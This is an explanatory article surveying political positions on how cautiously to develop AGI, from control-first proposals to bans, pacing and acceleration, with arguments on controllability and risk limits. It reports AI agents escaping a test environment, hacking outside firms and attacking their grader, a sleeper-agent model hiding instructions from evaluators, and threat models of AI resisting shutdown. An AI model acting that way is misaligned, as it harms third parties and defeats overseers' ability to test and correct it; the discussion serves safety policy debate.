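# How cautiously to develop artificial general intelligence: the political positions, from control as a precondition to acceleration

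## What is being disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Governments, campaigners, voters and the companies trying to build AGI disagree about how fast to develop it. Some think developers should first prove that people can control such a system. Others want to stop the work, outlaw the most powerful systems it produces, or slow it so that safety research keeps up. Their opponents want to speed it up, for its benefits or to keep the United States ahead of China. Some people think speed is the wrong thing to argue about.

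Recent events explain why several of these camps feel that time is short. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His company, Anthropic, put the share at more than 80% in June 2026. The next month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

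### The terms

AGI is the loosest of the terms in use, and people who talk about it can have quite different machines in mind. One way to picture it is as a remote worker who could do almost any desk job, from bookkeeping to handling contracts to fixing a website, as well as a competent employee. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it does only one thing. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses narrower milestones. An "Automated Coder" fully automates software engineering, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" outdoes the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A worked example in the paper puts these a year and a half apart, and someone who says that AGI is two years away could mean either.

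Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. In February 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the example of a system that runs a major corporation better than its executives could and surpasses leading scientists at original research, according to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*.

Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. The agents in the Hugging Face affair, which were taking a cybersecurity test, were not aligned. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance.

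Controllability is people's ability to direct, correct, limit and shut down a system, even one more capable than they are. It depends largely on seeing what the system does. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and found out only after the attack. One common safeguard is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has warned that this may become less effective as models do more computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

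Alignment and controllability are separate properties, and a system can have either one without the other. A trustee who manages a family's fortune may be wholly devoted to the family, but if no family member can follow the trustee's dealings, the family is not in control. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI now holds that even a perfectly aligned system of its own could slip beyond human control. The reverse case is more familiar, since a buggy program may do the wrong thing every time and still stop when someone pulls the plug.

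Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In a weak form, a person designs an experiment and judges the results, while a model writes the code. In the "full" form, a model designs and builds its successor with no human involvement. That is not yet possible, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). People disagree about how much the weaker kind already matters. Amodei believes that it has made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, point out in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that an independent index of AI capabilities showed no recent speedup as of August.

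### Speed, proof and authority

The dispute is about how fast AI capabilities should grow, what a developer must show before taking the next step, and who decides. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often argue publicly as if it did.

Much of the dispute over speed may come from different forecasts of how fast AI will advance. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Opponents read it as a demand to slow down. Yet the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Mowshowitz, who sympathises with the letter,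 thinks that most signatories want AI to move at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, but expect a far steeper acceleration and want to be able to restrain it.

Rules about proof of safety need not set a pace for development. The AI Futures Project gives an example of a rule that limits speed and one that requires proof. Under its compute rule, a developer would have to use perhaps 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving little for building stronger models, however safe those might be. Under its risk rule, outside assessors would estimate the danger that a company's work creates, and the government would set a ceiling. A company with a strong case for the safety of its next model could proceed. The ceiling in the example is a 1% chance per month of permanent human disempowerment or extinction. The group itself calls this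 enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that US aviation rules allow.

Amodei has suggested something closer to the risk rule. In his checkpoint system, as described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, a model that reached a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, separates capability restraint from safety progress and from risk evaluation. A developer can hold back for a year without learning anything, or make its models safer without a reliable way to tell by how much.

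Authority is the least worked-out of the three. In 2023 OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that nobody at the company knew how to design the mechanism. In November 2026 Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming, but he did not say how it would decide. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets US states go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The industry's main campaign network instead wants one federal law that overrides state laws. So two people can agree on a rule, such as a 60-day wait before a developer uses a new model to work on its successor, and still disagree about whether a company, a state legislature,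 a federal agency or a treaty should impose it.

People also disagree about whether humans should keep making the decisions at all. Critics call the plan to let AI systems take charge "handoverism". Altman and Brockman reject a gradual handover. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that they or anyone else has a workable alternative, other than not building superintelligence.

### What a slowdown can slow

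"Slowing AI" can mean slowing the training of new models, their use inside the company that made them, their release, or the building of data centres.

Pretraining is the first, longest and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large dataset. Anthropic postponed this stage for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while continuing smaller internal research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It still released two new models that November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

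Fist and Khan observe that companies appear to use their best models in-house for weeks to months before releasing them to the public. A rule that only delayed release would not affect that use, and it would widen the gap between the models companies have and those available to everyone else. A rule that restricts internal use can reverse the order, so that release comes first. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to develop the next one. Amodei's version is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic is currently trying out a 14-day waiting period.

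Data centres are a blunter target. A ban on building them would slow AI research, but Fist and Khan object that it would also deny new computing power to economic growth and to problems unrelated to AI research. It would not stop developers from training on the machines they already have. The AI Futures Project offers the opposite approach as a stopgap, a rule that companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. Frontier training would stop, and the public could use existing models more than before.

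The stages are connected. Under that last rule, engineers would keep making models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data for later. Releasing a model also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs. Still, a law could treat the stages separately. Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

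### The positions

Control first, halting and pacing are easy to confuse because all three restrain developers. A halt would prevent a company from starting a large training run. Pacing would make it start later or scale up more slowly. Control first would let it start once it had shown that people will be able to control the resulting system, which could happen soon, much later or never.

OpenAI, a company long associated with rapid AI development, published the clearest recent statement of the control-first view, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each capability threshold, and they say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

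Others consider that too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The AI researcher David Krueger told The Indian Express (*The AI safety debate*) that he wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares pacing to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop the car.

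According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war*, accelerationists believe humanity should expand AI's capabilities as quickly as possible, without government meddling or what they regard as overhyped safety concerns. President Trump's administration puts American dominance over China ahead of new restrictions, and Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". In *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups active in US politics, Kate Gage (2026) describes another camp, the "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself.

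Few people have said what would change their minds, but Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. The other entries in the last column below are inferences from the reasons each camp gives.

| Position | What it wants | Main reason | Leading holders | Fact that would most change its holders' minds |
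|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control first | No step past a capability threshold until the developer demonstrates adequate safeguards | People may be unable to control even a well-aligned system that far exceeds them | Altman and Brockman, in their statement of November 2026 | Proof that control holds well above human level, or that it cannot |
| Ban or halt | A law against superintelligence, or an immediate stop to frontier development | Nobody knows how to control such systems or where the danger begins | Sanders, Casar, Krueger, Häggström | A method of control that independent scientists accept as sound for superintelligence |
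| Pacing | Capability growth slow enough for safety work to keep up | Added time is valuable now that models are capable enough to study; a full stop would help authoritarian states | Amodei, Ball, many signatories of the open letter | Evidence that safe AI is impossible, or that self-improvement will not speed progress much |
| Acceleration | The fastest possible progress, with few rules | AI means abundance, and regulation entrenches the largest companies | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | A disaster that plainly came from loss of control |
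| National race | American dominance over China | A slowdown that China did not match would give away the lead | Trump and much of his administration | A slowdown agreement that each side could verify |
| Rejection of the question | Limits on the industry's power | What matters is who controls AI | The campaign groups Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Evidence that speed itself endangers people, whoever is in charge |

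Individuals combine positions from different rows. Brockman signed OpenAI's call for limits, but he and his wife Anna also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the campaign network that Andreessen and Horowitz fund. Amodei asks for pacing, but in the same essay he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the premise of the national race. Altman professed his love of "technological acceleration" in the same post where he asked for a ceiling on superintelligence.

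The popular labels also group together different positions. A tracker of campaign spending in the 2026 elections sorted the money into "pro-safety" and "pro-innovation". Gage found two camps under "pro-safety". One, backed by Anthropic, seeks binding rules because advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the other wants to make the industry's money politically toxic. "Acceleration" also covers several aims. Silicon Valley accelerationists invoke China when they argue for unfettered development (UnHerd, 2025), which combines the case for building fast with the case for beating a rival. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 promised deregulation, the defeat of American adversaries and a policy centred on American workers, though the last could easily call for slower development.

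## The argument that control must come first

People who want developers to show that they can control superintelligence before they build it make roughly the same argument, though they disagree about much else, including whether anyone will ever manage to show this.

1. AI systems that outmatch people at nearly all cognitive work are feasible, and companies are trying to build them.
2. Nobody yet knows how to specify the goals of such a system, or how to verify which goals it has.
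3. If people lost control of such a system, they might never get it back.
4. Nobody should run a risk of that kind above some low limit, whatever the benefits.
5. So developers must show that people can control such a system before they build it.

The first three premises are about AI, while the fourth is about how to make decisions. People often leave the fourth unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Someone could accept that humans may permanently lose control of superintelligence and still think that a cure for cancer is worth the risk.

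*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) argues that control depends on whether people's authority holds when a system's default behaviour is unsafe or in dispute. A person does not have to approve every step the system takes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that being in charge always involves delegating, so no person or organisation actively controls every component of anything complicated.

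The case for the first premise is that human ability does not appear to be an upper limit. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of the board game Go. Within about a year, programs went from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Someone who does not expect superintelligence until 2060 can accept this argument but feel less urgency.

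### Yudkowsky and Soares

The bluntest version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

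The argument starts from the persistence that makes an AI useful. To finish a long project, a system has to work around unexpected obstacles without dropping its objective. MIRI compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which finds a new plan when an opponent spoils its first and never goes easy on its opponent. A superintelligence with the same persistence and the wrong goal would treat people who tried to correct it or switch it off as obstacles. It would not need a survival instinct, since a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running.

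According to this argument, an AI's goal would be wrong because of how the AI is trained. Developers "grow" modern AI, in the sense that a learning algorithm adjusts a network until its outputs score well, and nobody designs the network's inner workings or can read much of them. Training acts on behaviour, and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour for as long as training lasts. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar and fat that was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

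This gives developers two problems. They have to choose a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, and they have to get the system to adopt it. MIRI thinks they are so far from solving the second problem that the first hardly matters yet, because they don't know how to make a system pursue any chosen goal, even a flawed one.

Engineers usually solve problems by failing and trying again, but MIRI expects many of the problems of controlling AGI to appear only in systems powerful enough to prevent a second try.

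Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for mathematical proof of safety. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because it would cover a model of the world and the model may be wrong. Their example is the "rowhammer" attack. A computer's circuit diagram may show that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but a program that rewrites the adjacent cells fast enough can change it through electrical disturbance. They accept justified risks, but they compare AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seatbelts. In *Resources for Chapter 10*, they define success as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe.

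Several critics attack the second premise. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that language models only predict the next item in a sequence, and that engineers use traditional, inspectable methods to build the parts of an agent that set goals and make plans. If so, people understand the dangerous part. But this describes early agents better than recent ones. MIRI observed that OpenAI's o1 model, which did more long-term planning than its predecessors, also pursued tasks more tenaciously. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no engineer had written the plan.

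Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to contain more evidence. That seems a fair criticism of the 90% figure. The examples of chess programs and junk food show how a trained system could end up with the wrong goal and pursue it stubbornly, but not that it almost certainly will. The control-first argument doesn't depend on that stronger claim, though. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the book's thesis as only probably true, and still calls it "highly unwise" to build superintelligence under anything like current conditions.

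According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions open. One is how hard alignment is, which bears on the second premise. Another is whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, which bears on the third premise. The last is what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. If weaker systems give clear warnings or help with alignment research, developers may be at least partly prepared for the hard case.

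### Yampolskiy's kinds of control

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody will ever know how to control it fully. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
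|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Further down the table, the car is less likely to do something stupid because of a badly worded order, but the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both control and safety. People can give contradictory or malicious orders as long as they keep control, and handing it over leaves them at the machine's mercy, even if it treats them well.

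The dilemma is convincing at its two extremes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that literal obedience is unsafe and that full delegation is itself a loss of control. It treats loss of control as a failure of one of the two middle kinds of control, where developers trade some control for some safety. This trade can be small, since a passenger gives up little control when a car pulls onto the shoulder instead of braking in the fast lane.

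Yampolskiy's pessimism also depends on a very high standard of safety. He grants that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and that AI in general can become safer. But he holds that only 100% safety is good enough when humanity's existence is at stake, and no technology has ever met that standard. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, he and a co-author add that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain and predict its choices, and to verify those explanations and predictions. These requirements may be too strict, since a club player who cannot predict the next move of the chess program Stockfish can still close it. A superintelligence, however, might have prepared for people trying to shut it down.

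Yampolskiy's own position contains a tension. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of his paper, describes the control problem as unsolvable but then says that its status is not known with any confidence. He also quotes a warning from Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, and that a single counterexample would refute it.

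Even a proof that control is impossible might be useful. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thinks such a proof would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an unaligned one. For people who think control must come first, it would mean never building these systems rather than delaying them.

### Aguirre on speed and complexity

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people could lose control of AGI even if it has no bad goals. He imagines a chief executive who gets an AGI assistant because competitors are using them to make faster and better decisions. Its advice is consistently good, and it achieves what the executive wants by methods too intricate to follow. Eventually the executive's job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". Nobody has seized control, but the firm can no longer do without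 the system, just as the world cannot switch off the oil companies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases like this, in which competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions.

Aguirre made the argument more systematic in *Control Inversion* (2025). He says meaningful human control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that superintelligence would prevent people from meeting these five conditions, for three reasons. People trying to control it would be competing with something faster and more strategic than they are. Even a perfectly aligned system would exceed its overseers in speed, complexity and depth of thought. And companies and countries racing each other have little reason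 to maintain the controls they have.

Speed is the easiest of these problems to quantify. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than humans would do almost two years' worth of human thinking in the week a committee took to review one of its decisions. Aguirre compares the overseer to a chief executive who operates far more slowly than the company.

People sometimes control organisations that act too fast for them to follow. Shareholders see almost nothing of what a bank does in a day, but they can dismiss its management, relying on auditors, regulators and judges who are about as clever as the bankers. With superintelligence, the auditors would have to be AI systems too, and people would have to trust those systems.

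The third premise also has critics. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini separate the claims that AI systems might seek power, that they might obtain it, and that this could lead to catastrophe. A sceptic can reject any one of them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes the first two and asks whether people would end up disempowered.

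Aguirre concedes that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be a good one for people to live in, but says it "wouldn't be our world". He sees the loss of control as the harm itself, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill everyone. Someone who cares only about survival and comfort may find his argument unpersuasive. OpenAI took a position closer to Aguirre's in its November 2026 statement, which warned about a perfectly aligned system that escapes human control.

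### A different design

The second premise is that nobody can yet specify or verify a superintelligence's goals. Two well-known proposals allow for this to change, so neither would permanently rule out building one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In his design, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those are and learns about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose a household robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 6 points or −4 points to its owner. If it acts without asking, its expected score is (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 point. If it leaves its off switch alone and lets the owner veto the action, it gets 6 points in the good case and 0 in the bad one, which raises its expected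 score to 3.

The incentive disappears once the robot is sure what its owner wants, and it weakens if the owner often judges badly. Yampolskiy quotes Russell as giving two practical reasons for optimism. A machine could learn from the huge record of people doing things and others reacting. Companies also have a commercial motive, because one domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would put the industry out of business. Russell has called solving the safety problem well enough to move forward "feasible but not easy".

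*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI that has no goals. The proposed "Scientist AI" combines a model that produces theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. An agent told to cure a disease would run experiments, spend money and perhaps deceive someone who stood in its way, whereas a Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a particular drug works and explain why.

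Predictions can also influence the world. An election forecast may change how people vote, and a system with a hidden agenda could exploit that. Bengio and colleagues would have the system answer as if it did not exist, or at least did not affect the events in question. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing brings it closer to that solution. By contrast, they cite experiments in which agents trained with more computing became more prone to deception.

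They propose three uses for the system: helping human scientists, checking an agent's proposed actions and blocking any that are too likely to cause harm, and helping researchers build superintelligence more safely. People who want superintelligence never to exist do not share that last aim. MIRI expects that safer ways of building AI exist in principle, but regards them as a distant hope.

The Scientist AI is still a research plan, and the market is moving toward agents because customers pay for systems that act. Bengio and colleagues seem to think society may build such agents anyway, and they propose the guardrail partly for that case.

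### The undecidability proof

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) supports the second premise by proving mathematically that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The proof builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction.

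The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm exists. Given any program R and any input D, it always reports correctly whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs sealed off from the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I. When T finishes, it runs a routine that harms people.
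4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer also settles whether T stops on I, and this works for every T and every I.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program and could harm people if it did the wrong thing. A safeguard that always allowed the machine's harmless actions and always stopped its harmful ones would need the procedure that the proof rules out.

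The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion drawn from it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about a procedure for checking arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable, and engineers have verified that a whole operating system meets its specification. They can also write code that is easy to check, and they could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

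Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They grant that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works for restricted classes of software such as train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the whole world and be able to compute anything computable, so it would fall outside those classes. CSER doubts that solving the problems people care about requires a system that general.

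A better reply to CSER is that developers do not build today's systems to be checkable. MIRI quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Nobody can state "does not harm people" as a precise property of a model's billions of numbers, and nobody could check it if they did. CSER concedes as much when it says that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. Halting isn't the difficulty here, because one pass through a typical language model always finishes. The second premise therefore rests on how companies train AI, which could change. If they trained it differently, the theorem would still be true but would matter little.

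Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checker can be right about every program, but a regulator who demanded proof of control would not need such a checker. The theorem allows a checker that approves only systems it can show to be safe and rejects all others. It would reject some harmless systems, and it might reject all of today's networks.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks could bring the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never to zero. In the 2016 version of their paper, they noted that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They were unsure whether this confidence would extend to superintelligence.

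### A limit on risk

Since some error rate will always remain, the argument depends on its fourth premise, a binding limit on risk. Such a limit rules out every option above a set level of risk, whatever its benefits. Under the more usual rule of weighing benefits against risks, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite risk.

Suppose a government has three options (the numbers here are invented). It values a permanent loss of control at −1,000, in the same units as the benefits, and will accept at most a 0.5% chance of such a loss.

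| Option | Benefit if all goes well | Chance of permanent loss | Expected value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 2% | 78 | No |
| Build after ten years of control research | 60 | 0.1% | 58.9 | Yes |
| Never build | 0 | 0% | 0 | Yes |

The expected value of building now is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78, so a government that only weighs expected benefits against expected harms will build now. A government that also limits the risk it will accept rules that out and waits ten years. Raising the benefit of building now from 100 to 1,000 would strengthen the first government's reason to build but wouldn't change the second's decision. The second government still builds eventually, because once the risk is below its limit it weighs benefits as usual, and building later is worth more than never building.

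A government that weighs the risks against the benefits would also wait if it counted the loss as about −2,000 or worse. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how bad the loss would be. A limit can also be more permissive than weighing, because someone who weighs and regards human extinction as infinitely bad would refuse even the 0.1% risk that the limit allows.

One reason to set a limit, rather than only weigh risks against benefits, is that the weighing depends on a number that people more or less make up, and the companies that supply the estimates of benefit stand to profit from them. Another is that the risk falls on billions of people who never agreed to it. But delay also harms people, because the benefits that a cautious government gives up may include medicines that would have saved people who are ill now. Calculations in favour of speed start from that loss.

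Someone also has to set the limit on acceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues write that their guardrail would allow or block an action "based on our risk tolerances", but they do not settle whose tolerances those are. They also warn that some operators may decide, by their own judgment, that releasing a dangerous system is worth it. A developer who sets its own limit can raise it when a competitor gets ahead. Yampolskiy's standard amounts to a limit of zero, which makes requiring control first a permanent ban.

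Small risks also add up, so a limit on risk has to state what it covers. A hundred systems that each carry an independent 0.1% risk would together carry about a 10% risk. A ceiling of 1% per month, the AI Futures Project's example, would allow a risk of more than 11% over a year.

The risk may also be impossible to estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has spoken of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion of an existential threat above 50%. MIRI's leaders give a figure over 90%. Many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%, according to surveys that Bengio and colleagues cite. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and a 0.5% limit is far more precise than any estimate anyone could compare with it.

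Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, people should evaluate the risk carefully before they take it. Scientists have applied the principle to geoengineering and to research that makes pathogens more dangerous. In practice, it requires developers to provide a credible estimate of the risk before they get permission to proceed. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio worries that society could otherwise sleepwalk into a catastrophe that many people knew was possible. But developers may never be able to produce a credible estimate, and the rule would then block safe systems along with dangerous ones.

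A regulator could test for control directly instead of relying on probabilities. Aguirre's five conditions would be a reasonable list of what to test, and OpenAI's proposal for safeguards at each capability threshold is similar. But a system may behave well because it can tell it is being tested. In its "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model did not reveal them during evaluations, and it reasoned, though rather poorly, about when to lie to its evaluators. MIRI compares such tests to trying to learn whether a candidate for high office would abuse power by giving them some in a board game while they know you are watching.

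### Amodei's reply

Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on the people who build the technology and the societies that govern it. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see its inner workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The risk will never be zero, he writes, but the right choices can make it very small. He is mainly disputing the second premise, since he thinks careful developers can learn to shape and inspect a system's goals as they go.

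Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He grants that carelessness can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

A supporter of control first can agree with Amodei that the risk depends on the builder. The risk that a bridge collapses also depends on its builder, so a city wants to see the engineer's calculations before it opens the road. "Very small" is also not a limit until someone says how small and who checks.

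The two sides disagree about where evidence of control would come from. Amodei expects to gather it by carefully building successive models and studying each one. If he is right, putting control first may turn out much like pacing, because each model supplies the evidence a developer needs before building the next. MIRI expects the decisive problems to appear only in systems too powerful to correct. If MIRI is right, good behavior in earlier models would reveal little about how those systems would behave.

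## Proposals to ban or halt

If the worst control problems appear only in systems too powerful to correct, development has to stop before anyone builds one. People who accept this still disagree about where to stop, and most campaigners want some combination of a ban on superintelligence and an immediate halt to development. A ban would forbid something that does not exist yet, so companies could continue until they came close to building it. A halt would stop even work on models that would have turned out harmless, because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce the dangerous one.

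### What would lift a ban

The broadest appeal for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Sanders later quoted these words in a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

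More than 100,000 people signed the one-sentence statement on superintelligence, including Hinton and Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement's brevity makes it easy to agree on. It contains no test for superintelligence and names no enforcer, and unlike the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, it sets no date.

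The second condition lets the public veto even a safe design. Voters might not want to live alongside a superintelligence even if scientists agreed that people could control it. The first condition is harder to apply. Yampolskiy thinks full control is impossible and Amodei thinks careful developers can manage the risk, so they would never both join a consensus. "Broad" presumably allows for some dissenters, but nobody has settled how many are acceptable or who would count them.

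ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants a fixed-term ban on superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI's director Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes 20 years, during which governments would build institutions able to handle superintelligence. They would also forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of their environment. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty, enforced by an international agency, to halt the training of the most powerful general models until developers can build them safely and under democratic control.

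### Promises to stop

The companies themselves have promised to stop under certain conditions. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, demanding that they keep these promises. The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, quotes three pledges. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached a critical level of risk it could not mitigate. The same year OpenAI promised to halt at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

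Sanders argued that the moment had come, citing the attack on Hugging Face, similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta, and the first use of AI to create new viruses. He ended his letter by threatening that the Senate would act if the companies didn't.

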